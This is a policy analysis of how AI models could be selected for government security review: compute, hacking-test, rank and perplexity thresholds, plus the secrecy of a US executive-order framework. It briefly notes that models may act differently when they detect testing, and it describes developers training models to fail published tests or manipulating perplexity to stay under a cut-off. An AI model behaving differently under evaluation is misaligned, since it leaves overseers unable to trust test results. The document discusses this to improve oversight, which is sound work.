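**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and word fragments in its training text. For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, are for processing the token, and about four are for working out how to adjust the parameters. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP). Meta could have calculated this before training began.

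That total falls between the two figures that lawmakers use most.

| Rule | Training compute | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | In force |
| President Biden's 2023 executive order | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 1047 | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and a training cost above $100 million | Vetoed in 2024 |
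| California's SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | In force |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Bill in Congress, 2026 |

To cross the higher line, Meta would have had to train the same model on about 41 trillion tokens.

The EU's rules on systemic risk consider both training compute and capability. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that the rules cover any model that exceeds 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and that the European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities are equivalent. A developer whose model falls below the threshold therefore can't be certain that it is exempt. Biden's order used compute alone to determine who had to report, pending a fuller definition from the Commerce Department.

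California's legislators tried two ways of keeping a compute threshold up to date. The May 2024 version of SB 1047 also covered any model likely to perform as well as a 10<sup>26</sup>-FLOP model from 2024, which would have brought in more models as training became more efficient. After objections that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced this test with the $100 million cost condition. Because a model had to meet both the compute and cost conditions, falling chip prices would gradually have exempted models above the compute threshold.

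SB 53 has since become a template. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as the states with frontier AI laws. Illinois was the latest. Governor JB Pritzker signed its law on 6 July, according to PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Law Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* (2026). Although SB 53 contains a numerical threshold, the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) still treats which companies the law should cover as a choice that California has to make. A federal definition could also matter to the states, because all three laws let developers meet some state duties by following substantially equivalent federal standards, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026).

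### What the count leaves out

Training compute is easy to predict and takes almost no effort to check, but it is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for the risk officials care about. De Mooy calls compute "a screen, not a definition of risk".

Better training methods weaken the link between training compute and capability. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, five months after Llama 3.1 405B. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token, so the formula uses 37 billion. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, that gives 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, less than a tenth of Llama's total. DeepSeek nevertheless reported better scores than Llama's on most tests. A threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would cover Llama but not V3.

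If the training compute needed for a given level of hacking ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that needs 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP now would need about 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> next year and 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> the year after. It would be below California's threshold after the first year and below the EU's soon after the second.

Developers also do much of their work after the main training run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks such as writing code, and the training strengthens whatever earned a high score. SB 53 counts the computing operations used in this later training, but adding them to the total assumes that every operation matters equally. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, from the research group Epoch AI, points out that different uses of compute contribute unequally to what a model can do. A short period of reinforcement learning on hacking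 tasks might make a model much more dangerous while adding very little to the count. Epoch AI also mentions the tools a model gets when people use it, such as web search and coding environments, which take no training compute. It still thinks compute has advantages that many other measures lack.

The count also excludes computing done when the model is used. A model can write out thousands of steps of reasoning, or attempt a break-in fifty times, without changing its training total. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) argued that the shift toward computing during use undermined laws that assumed more capable AI would come from more pretraining (the main run, in which a model learns to predict text). He was writing when the gains from pretraining seemed to be running out, but they have since returned. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*,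 Cotra and Denain (2026) found that OpenAI's main measure of pretraining progress has improved about seven times faster since February 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Compute may therefore be a better guide now than it looked in early 2025, although some of the new progress probably comes from better methods rather than more chips.

A 10<sup>26</sup> threshold would also be of little practical help to testers with limited time. When Biden signed his order, that figure was well above the training compute of any known model, so a model that crossed it was likely to be something new. By late 2026, the main models from all the leading developers have probably crossed it. If about eleven models a quarter are worth reviewing and CAISI can fully review three to six, a compute threshold would let companies know that their models are in the pool but would not help CAISI choose among them.

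### How quickly a legal threshold can change

If a numerical threshold will go out of date, someone needs the power to change it. American export controls on supercomputers show what can happen otherwise. In the 1990s the rules defined a supercomputer by its theoretical speed, in millions of operations per second. Ordinary computers soon passed the limit, and the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself stopped making sense, and according to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* the controls were "ineffective at best" for several years.

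An agency can usually revise a definition faster than Congress can, but still slowly compared with the pace of AI. The required notice and comments take from several months to several years, and the finished rule takes effect 30 to 60 days later. White House review of important rules can add several more months. If the compute needed for a dangerous ability falls by two-thirds a year, a threshold that was right when the agency started work will be more than twice as high as it should be when the agency issues it nine months later. Agencies can skip some of these steps for good cause, as the Commerce Department did in October 2023 when it waived the usual waiting period for a rule on selling AI chips to China.

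The Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright* also made vague definitions riskier. Before it, judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Institute for Law & AI paper illustrates the change with a 2010 Department of Energy rule that counted electric motors of up to three horsepower as "small." Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above one horsepower was not small, and lost because the court deferred to the department. Today the court would decide for itself which reading was better. If Congress regulated "frontier models" without saying who defines them, a developer just above an agency's threshold could bring the same kind of case.

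Congress can prevent much of this by explicitly giving an agency the job. But if the law only lets the agency adjust a compute figure, the agency might not be allowed to replace compute with a better measure. Very broad permission is also risky, because the Supreme Court has become more suspicious of laws that leave major policy choices to agencies.

The scheme in Executive Order 14409 is voluntary, so none of these steps apply to its threshold. The NSA's director could therefore change the threshold during a company's training run.

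### Measured capability

The most direct way to find models that are good at hacking is to test them for hacking. Suppose testers give each model 100 tasks and treat any model that completes at least 60 as covered. A model that would complete 57 per cent of such tasks in the long run has about a 30 per cent chance of reaching 60 by luck, a false positive. A model that would complete 63 per cent has about a 23 per cent chance of falling short, a false negative. With 400 tasks and the same 60 per cent threshold, the chance of a false positive drops to about 12 per cent and that of a false negative to about 10 per cent.

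Adding tasks to the test reduces the effect of luck, but it doesn't help if the tasks are unlike real attacks. Some models will do well on the test but be fairly harmless in practice, and others will do badly but be dangerous. Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for a quarter with eleven new models, four of which are actually dangerous.

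| Cut-off | Models covered | Dangerous models covered | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 60 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 70 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

A cut-off of 50 would give CAISI more full reviews than it can do. At 70, some reviewers would be idle while two dangerous models were released untested. The best cut-off depends on how many testers CAISI has as well as how dangerous the models are, and it should fall if Congress gives CAISI more money.

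The score also depends on how hard the testers try. If a model has a 20 per cent chance of completing a task in one attempt, and each attempt is independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts is 1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or 67 per cent. Allowing five attempts instead of one would therefore move the model from far below a 60 per cent cut-off to above it. Real attempts are less independent, because a model that fails a task once often fails it again for the same reason. Better tools and longer time limits have similar effects to extra attempts, so a capability threshold means little unless it also fixes the number of attempts, the tools and the budget. A developer that knew the cut-off but not these conditions could test its own model and still misjudge whether it reached the threshold.

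Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, expects this awareness to increase as models improve. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and his company has good reason to want its tests to remain informative. If he is right, a low score will become weaker evidence that a model is safe.

The August framework's condition that a model poses "national security risks" is about risk rather than capability. In principle, risk is the best criterion, since it could exempt a very capable model that is demonstrably hard to misuse. But risk is even harder to measure than capability, because it depends on safeguards, on who can use the model and on what defenders have already fixed. It is also the criterion that developers are least able to apply to their own models.

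Capability tests cannot give developers a firm answer until the model is finished. A company could test a partly trained version, and researchers can forecast some benchmark scores quite well from smaller models. However, these forecasts work best for the main training run, and much of a model's hacking ability may come from the reinforcement learning that follows. An early test can identify models clearly above or below the threshold, but it is least reliable for those near it.

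### Rank

The August framework's phrase "state-of-the-art" compares a model with its rivals, so the threshold moves whenever the best model improves. Scores from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, show how the wording of such a rule affects which models it covers. In November 2026 the firm gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 on its Intelligence Index, in *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. The same month, in *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36*, it gave Meta's Muse Wonder 44 and the cheaper Muse Ember 36. The table shows how a fixed rule and a relative rule would apply to these three models, before and after a hypothetical release of a rival model that scores 76.

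| Model | Score | Above 40 | Within 10 points of a leader at 65 | Within 10 points of a leader at 76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Muse Wonder | 44 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Muse Ember | 36 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Meta would have to prepare Muse Wonder for a review under the fixed rule but not under the relative one. Anthropic's model would lose its status because of the rival's launch, even though the model itself hadn't changed. If a launch came during a review, it would be unclear whether the testers should finish.

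The line can also fall. If officials forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5.2, as they did with Fable 5, and the next-best model scored 54, the rule would then cover Muse Wonder. Officials would need to decide whether a withdrawn or unreleased model can count as the leader. Developers hold models that are stronger than those on sale, and no company can see its competitors' scores before launch, so only the government could apply a rule that included unreleased models.

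Rank has a large advantage for testers because it can match the number of models to the staff available. A rule covering the five highest-ranked models always covers five, but a rule covering every model within ten points of the leader may cover more or fewer, depending on how many companies are close together at the top. Neither rule helps a developer predict in January whether its model will be tested in May.

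Ten points may not mean the same thing from one year to the next, either. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that benchmark scores can put models in order but cannot show how far apart they are. The method behind another index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, helps to explain why. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on how Anthropic used the method for Mythos Preview, describes it as placing models and benchmarks on a single scale. In its simplest form, the expected score is:

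**score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(ability − difficulty)</sup>)**

The same gain in ability raises a benchmark score by less when a model is already close to 100 per cent. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent, and one more unit of ability raises its score to 73 per cent. A model four units above the difficulty scores 98.2 per cent, and one more unit raises its score only to 99.3 per cent. Estimating ability across many benchmarks reduces this problem, but the result still depends on which benchmarks go into the index, and most of those that Anthropic used were too easy for Mythos Preview.

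A general index also does not measure hacking ability. It combines many kinds of task, so a model trained specially for cyber attacks could rank well below the leaders and still be more dangerous than some of them. Officials could instead rank models on a hacking test. That ranking would measure the relevant ability, but it would still be unpredictable, and officials would have to test every plausible model to find out which ones ranked highest.

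Another option is to count a model as frontier only until officials are familiar with its abilities and risks. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* compares this with the Toxic Substances Control Act, under which the Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of known chemicals and treats any substance not on the list as new. A review is valuable because it may find something nobody has found before, and this approach reflects that better than rank does. A second model with the same abilities as one already reviewed would not count as frontier, even if it ranked first in the world by a small margin. The rule would be harder to apply to models than to chemicals, because no test for whether two models are alike is as clear as the tests chemists use to tell whether two molecules are identical.

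### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. For each token in the text, the model assigns probabilities to the possible options. If it gives the correct token a probability of one half in one place and one eighth in another, the geometric mean is one quarter. Its perplexity is then 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, also called pretraining loss. Lower values of either mean better predictions.

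Pachocki proposed it on 22 November as a way to compare developers. He published OpenAI's figures for 13 models, measured on a sample of the company's code that it had kept out of their training. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A later model started producing groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, though he doesn't know what they will be.

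He wants developers to agree on limits they will not cross until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. OpenAI meant perplexity as a limit on development, but it could also serve as a threshold for government review.

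A perplexity threshold would be less likely than a compute threshold to miss a model like DeepSeek's V3, because perplexity improves when a developer finds a more efficient way to train, even if the compute total doesn't rise. Perplexity is also available earlier than a capability score. A developer can watch it fall during the main training run and forecast its final value weeks or months before the model is finished.

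Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), where he published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss "an excellent research tool". But he sees serious drawbacks in using it as a limit, chiefly that it takes no account of reinforcement learning. The clearest evidence, cited in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), is that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 have roughly the same loss but score 127 and 149 on a capability index. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026), a Chinese commentary on Kaplan's post, relays the other figures.

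| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A threshold at 0.89 would have covered GPT-4.5 but missed the two reasoning models, both of which were more capable. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 came from later stages of training and from reasoning, because its models' perplexity barely changed. He still welcomes perplexity as one of several measures.

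Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how fast a perplexity threshold would go out of date. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and fitted a line that predicted each model's capability score from its perplexity and release date. At the same perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models overall gained 13.3 points a year, so about 52 per cent of the progress would have continued under a fixed perplexity limit. That estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 35 to 75 per cent, and Ivanov cautions that it may not apply to closed models. If it does, models just short of a perplexity threshold would become more capable at about half the speed of the frontier. Developers might deliberately speed up these gains, since a limit on pretraining would encourage them to put more work into reinforcement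 learning.

Faster progress in pretraining makes it even harder to choose a number. Cotra and Denain fitted a trend to OpenAI's figures for 2022 to early 2026 and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year. At that rate, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years. On the trend since February, log-perplexity falls by about 0.156 a year, and the same decrease takes less than five months. A company that planned on the old trend would have expected to go through several generations of models before reaching a 0.70 threshold.

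Companies would also need to measure the same thing. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, explains that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two equally good models each predict a 1,000-character passage with a total loss of 225. If one company splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 300, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.75, even though both have a loss of 0.225 per character. OpenAI employees replied that the difference was easy to correct, and they seem to be right.

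Deliberate manipulation is harder to rule out. Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing that letter, because it would give the text zero probability, but the model could still be highly capable. A company trying to stay below a threshold would choose something less obvious, such as making its model slightly worse at predicting the kind of text in the test. It would help to change the test text regularly and to use text written after the models' training data ends, as Ivanov did, because no company can have trained on it.

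### What would show that one measure is better

The table gives a judgement of each measure on the four properties. Better evidence is most likely to change the judgements on danger.

| Measure | Known before training? | Tracks danger? | Keeps its meaning? | Cheap to apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | Weakly | No, the same compute produces more ability each year | Yes |
| Score on a hacking test | No | Best, if the tasks resemble real attacks | Yes, until models complete nearly every task | Fairly, once the test exists |
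| Rank on a general index | No | Weakly for hacking | No, it moves by design | Yes, for released models |
| Perplexity | Partly, by forecast | Unknown for hacking | No, ability rises at a fixed perplexity | Yes, with a shared text |

No measure does well on both of the first two properties, so it is hard to settle the dispute between officials and developers with a better definition. Training compute is known early because the developer sets it in its plans. Hacking ability depends on what happens after that, and the more a developer can add after the main training run, the less closely compute will track it.

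CAISI could check how much these measures now differ, starting with the more than 40 evaluations it already has. For each model, it could record the planned compute, the perplexity, the result of a quick hacking test and the rank on the day training ended, and then compare these with what the full evaluation found. It should compare lists of the same length, for example by having each measure pick five models a quarter and counting how many of the models with serious findings were picked. A correlation with general capability, such as the one Ivanov calculated, would not be enough, because a measure can follow general ability closely and still miss a specialised hacking model.

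CAISI should set each threshold using older models and test it on newer ones, since almost any rule can be made to fit the past. For instance, testing a 2024 perplexity threshold on the next year's models would have shown how badly it handled reasoning. The sample also has to include some models that fell short of every threshold, because CAISI can't discover false negatives if it fully evaluates only the models it covers.

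The result could favour the developers. If compute picked out eight of every ten dangerous models and a hacking test picked out nine, officials might reasonably accept one more miss to get months of notice, especially if companies used the time to build better safeguards. If compute picked out only five, it would be hard to defend except as a way to choose which models to test briefly. CAISI has published neither figure, and the NSA has not said whether it has made the comparison.

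## Whether the threshold has to be secret

Officials who use a hacking test to decide which models to review also have to decide how much of the scheme to reveal. They could keep secret the test questions, the score that makes a model a covered frontier model, the categories of capability that count, and the review procedure. Executive Order 14409 classifies the questions and probably the score, but openly names one category. The White House has chosen not to publish the procedure.

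### What the order classifies

The word "classified" occurs once in the order, in section 3(a), where it describes the benchmarking process. The test questions are plainly part of that process, but the threshold score is less certain. The Federal Register text directs agencies to develop a classified process "to assess" hacking ability "and determine the threshold". If determining the threshold is one purpose of the process, the threshold is presumably classified too. If it is a separate task, the sentence doesn't make the threshold secret. Axios takes the threshold to be classified, and the NSA would probably treat it that way under either reading.

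| Part of the scheme | Under the order | What outsiders know |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | Classified | Nothing |
| Score that triggers coverage | Probably classified | No figure; in June an official used Mythos as the bar |
| Categories of capability | Public: "advanced cyber capabilities" | A leaked definition adds "national security risks" without explaining them |
| Procedure | Not classified, but agencies need not publish it | The outline in the order, and press reports |

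The White House has hardened its position on the procedure since August. That month an official told Axios that the fact that things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", which suggested that the framework was not classified. On 7 August the nonprofit group Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the text under the Freedom of Information Act. It sued in early September, and its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argued that the value of the records "is measured in weeks". The first batch, from the White House science office, ran to 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found that nearly all of it was blacked out.

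On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of the 30 records it had found for the four agencies, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). One is a seven-page document dated 31 July, titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The office claimed that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". It also cited a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information and an exemption for presidential communications, internal deliberations and legal advice. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the administration had reached an agreement with Protect Democracy in September.

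Some of these grounds look weak. The national security exemption covers only properly classified information, so officials must have classified at least part of the framework, either before or after the August remark. The exemption for internal deliberations fits poorly with a document that the White House had called complete and gone over with several companies. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who also filed a request, called final decisions like this one "textbook public records". No court seems to have ruled on any of this yet.

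### Why officials might want secrecy

No official has made a full public case for secrecy. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reports two brief defences: national security and the fact that the document is still evolving. The second is not very persuasive, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all revise their own safety frameworks in public.

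The national security argument for secrecy is strongest for the test questions. A realistic hacking test might ask a model to break into a copy of software that banks or power companies use. If the test relies on a flaw that nobody has fixed, publishing the question would help attackers exploit it. Even questions based on old, repaired flaws would show which systems the NSA worries about and which techniques it knows.

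Published questions also stop working as a test. A model that can solve half of all tasks but has already seen the answers to 30 of the test's 100 questions will score about 65 (30 plus half of the other 70). It will cross a cut-off of 60, although it would have scored only about 50 on unseen questions. A developer that wanted to avoid review could instead train its model to fail the published questions. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Max Fenkell of the testing company Scale AI said governments should have their own tests because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones, meaning that they learn the test more than the skill.

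Scale's benchmark, DualChem, shows how much a tester can reveal while protecting the questions. Scale built it with CAISI to measure how far models help with chemistry that has both harmless and harmful uses. The company announced the subject, the number of questions (600) and the overall results for about 30 models, but did not publish the test data. The models answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered two-thirds. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a NIST service that also grades models on exclusive data.

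Keeping the test questions secret makes it much harder for developers to aim just under a published cut-off, which is the concern behind hiding the cut-off itself. They can't rehearse on the real test, and luck can move the result by several points. With 100 tasks and a cut-off of 60, a model that completes 59 per cent of such tasks in the long run still has nearly an even chance of reaching the cut-off. To be 95 per cent sure of staying under, a developer would need to bring its model down to about 51 per cent, giving up nine points of ability to avoid a 30-day review.

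The risk of informing adversaries is also a reason to hide a list of the particular techniques the government tests for, but it gives little reason to hide a broad category such as hacking or biology. A detailed list would reveal to a foreign intelligence service which abilities go untested, and a public cut-off could help criminals find capable models that nobody had reviewed. But attackers can test any model they can use, and they already know that the August framework leaves out open-weight models, which they can run without a developer watching.

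### A label that developers cannot contest

On the day Trump signed the order, Christopher Koopman, chief executive of the Abundance Institute, objected that companies can decline to hand over a model but cannot decline the NSA's label, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. The NSA decides using a benchmark that the company can neither see nor challenge, and the order does not guarantee that the company will be told of the decision.

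Koopman is right about the text, but his point matters more for some models than others. The NSA can hardly test an unreleased closed model unless the developer supplies it, so a company that stays out of the framework will usually avoid the test. Once the model is on sale, the agency can buy access and test it, as any customer could. The order also places no duties on a developer whose model gets the label. But in June the Commerce Department used the government's own risk evaluation to justify taking two Anthropic models off the market, so an unfavourable finding can still lead to action against a developer under other laws.

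Secrecy also limits what a company's employees can tell each other. In its WSGR Data Advisor, the law firm Wilson Sonsini says it expects the designation to work as a classified intelligence function, with no public rulemaking. If so, an employee with a security clearance might learn why a model crossed the threshold and be unable to tell the engineers who built it. Foreign nationals usually can't get an American clearance, and a small developer may not employ anyone who has one. The NSA could partly solve this by giving an unclassified yes or no. The developer could then plan a release, but couldn't check whether the answer was right.

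Testers are quite likely to misclassify a model near the cut-off, and a company told only that its model is "covered" can't check how many attempts the testers allowed or which tools they provided. Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* contrasts this non-public benchmark with the training-compute thresholds that the government used before. A company can dispute a compute total by redoing the multiplication. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) also contrasts the non-public benchmark with the EU's public criteria.

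Officials could allow a challenge without revealing the questions. They could run the test again on fresh tasks and cover the model only if it reached 60 per cent both times. For a model that would complete 57 per cent of the tasks in the long run, the chance of being wrongly covered would fall from about 30 per cent to about 9. But a model at 63 per cent, which ought to be covered, would be missed about 41 per cent of the time instead of 23. Officials might therefore prefer to give the developer the testing conditions and let it point out mistakes. The scheme lacks an appeal because of how it was designed, since either option would keep the questions secret.

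### Error and favour

People outside the companies complain instead that they can't tell whether the government tests models competently or treats developers alike. Mingyan Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, points out that the NSA's director both sets the standard and applies it, and that no outside expert can catch errors.

In *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londoño (2026) argues that secrecy invites suspicion of favouritism. People may suspect that a company has political friends if the government approves its model, or that it is out of favour if the government blocks the model, as it did with Fable. Londoño thinks secrecy defeats the purpose of a government evaluation, which is to give the public a second opinion on the developer's safety claims. He accepts that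 officials should hide anything that would help someone carry out a cyber attack, but wants them to use "specific, targeted restrictions". He sees no justification for hiding the definitions of "covered model" and "state of the art", or the criteria for an evaluation.

Londoño assumes that the main aim is to reassure the public. The order's stated aims are mostly about security, and a secret review could still find flaws and get them fixed. His point about suspicion still holds. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* accuses the administration of playing companies off against one another and of retaliating against AI firms that restricted the use of their technology. Its lead counsel in the lawsuit, Deana El-Mallawany, called secret terms "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse" and said they lead to avoidable mistakes. None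 of this proves that officials have favoured anyone under the framework. But even an honest NSA director could not prove that they haven't if nobody outside can check decisions against the rule behind them.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington group that wants stricter federal rules on AI, compares the framework to bank regulation. In *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret* (Rocco), its president, Brad Carson, argued that outside auditors need to know how regulators define a violation, and that customers need to know that banks meet strong standards. The comparison is a good one, partly because bank regulation also leaves room for secrecy. Regulators publish their rules but keep their ratings of individual banks confidential.

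On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and more than two dozen other groups, ranging from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, wrote to Trump. They accepted that there may be legitimate reasons to withhold parts of the framework, but wanted its "standards, requirements, structure, and operational details" made public. They warned that sharing it only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' models. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reports that officials had generally excluded smaller and open-source developers from the discussions.

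Secrecy can hurt even companies that officials do not want to restrict, such as open-weight developers. Axios reports that the framework expressly exempts released open models. Yet Nolan found that companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model voluntarily, and some feared that customers would move to closed models that looked "government-approved". Officials also told the industry in August that they might bring open models into the framework later, so even an exempt company has a reason to want to see the text.

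### How far the export-control precedent goes

Export controls show that a government can publish technical criteria and still keep its security judgements secret. The Congressional Research Service likens covered frontier models to dual-use goods such as sensors, lasers and avionics. About forty countries coordinate their controls on these goods through the Wassenaar Arrangement. The Commerce Department publishes its own list of controlled goods, often with exact numbers that exporters can check their products against. For example, the list covers, with many exceptions, encryption products that use a symmetric key longer than 56 bits or an RSA key longer than 512 bits. The department keeps individual licence applications confidential, along with the intelligence it uses to judge foreign customers.

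Key length makes a good public criterion because it is closely related to how hard the encryption is to break, which is what the government cares about. Someone who tries every 56-bit key needs up to 2<sup>56</sup> attempts, or about 72 quadrillion, and each extra bit doubles the number. The relation fails if the algorithm has a hidden weakness, as HAWK did, but otherwise it is exact. AI has no comparable measure, since training compute is only a loose guide to how well a model can hack.

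Even the encryption figure is out of date. By 1999 a purpose-built machine and a network of volunteers' computers could together find a 56-bit key in less than a day. Ordinary products now use 128 or 256 bits, so the published figure covers nearly all of them, and the department relies on exceptions to let most of them be exported. A compute threshold that every leading model has crossed is outdated in much the same way.

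Export controls also provide the best evidence that companies design products to fit a published limit. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, using limits on both processing power and the speed of the connections between chips. Within weeks Nvidia was offering the A800, a version of its A100 chip with connections slow enough to be legal. The department rewrote the rule a year later. From the government's point of view, the year of A800 sales was the downside of publishing the limits. But Nvidia could not have obeyed limits it didn't know, and thousands of other exporters have to apply the same list to their own goods. With AI models, officials could tell the handful of leading developers the threshold privately, so there is less practical need to publish it.

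The government can publish a criterion and still keep some control over what falls below it. The Commerce Department can send an "is informed" letter about goods that its list doesn't mention, which is how it stopped Fable 5. The NSA could similarly publish a general threshold and keep the right to ask for a model below it. This combination of public criteria, private judgements and a power to make exceptions carries over from export controls to AI, but the precise numerical thresholds don't, because nobody has found a number that tracks the danger of AI models well enough.

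### The halt to CAISI's public reports

CAISI published some of its evaluations until June 2026, which gave outsiders some information about the government's methods. That month, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told it to stop publishing them, according to a Wall Street Journal account relayed by Gizmodo. CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally. Some people in the administration thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

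On 30 June Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". In his letter (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026), he supported a larger role for the NSA but argued that published findings help other researchers and American developers. His main example was CAISI's work on security flaws in DeepSeek's models, which warned businesses away from unsafe Chinese software.

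In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre's reports had stopped, despite the GLM-5.2 assessment in July. Scale, rather than the centre, published the chemistry benchmark that came out on 28 October, and the centre's reports had still not resumed by 8 November. That day, ABC News carried an Associated Press story that officials had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry, though the story gives no example of this. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

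Protecting test questions is a weak reason for the halt, because CAISI can report a result without printing the questions. The case for withholding a detailed ranking of models by hacking skill is better, because the ranking might help a criminal choose one. That case is weak for open-weight models such as DeepSeek's, since anyone can download them and run the comparison, and buyers need the warning. It is stronger for an unreleased model that found a flaw nobody has fixed. CAISI could delay that part of a report until the patch is out.

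### What can reasonably stay secret

**The test questions should stay secret.** Even critics of the framework mostly accept this. Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, said there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but "there is no good reason to hide how the program works." The case for secrecy weakens over time. Once software makers have fixed the flaws and the NSA has retired a set of questions, releasing it would let outside experts judge whether the tests were good.

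Whether **the exact score** should be secret is a closer call. The number means almost nothing without the test questions, so secrecy gains the government little and publication would do little for developers. Developers need to know roughly how capable a covered model is. Officials could tell them by comparison with a model already in use, as one official did in June when he set the threshold at Mythos. The main risk of publishing the score is that a company could build a close imitation of the test and train its model to stay below the threshold, but it would still have to leave a wide margin for chance. So the score can stay classified if the approximate level is public and a developer can get its own result.

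The categories of capability should be public. The order already discloses that hacking counts. If "national security risks" also covers biological weapons, disclosing that would reveal nothing a foreign government couldn't guess, since OpenAI and Anthropic publish their own biological thresholds. A developer that doesn't know biological weapons are covered might leave those tests out of its preparations. The techniques that the NSA looks for within each category should stay secret, along with the test questions.

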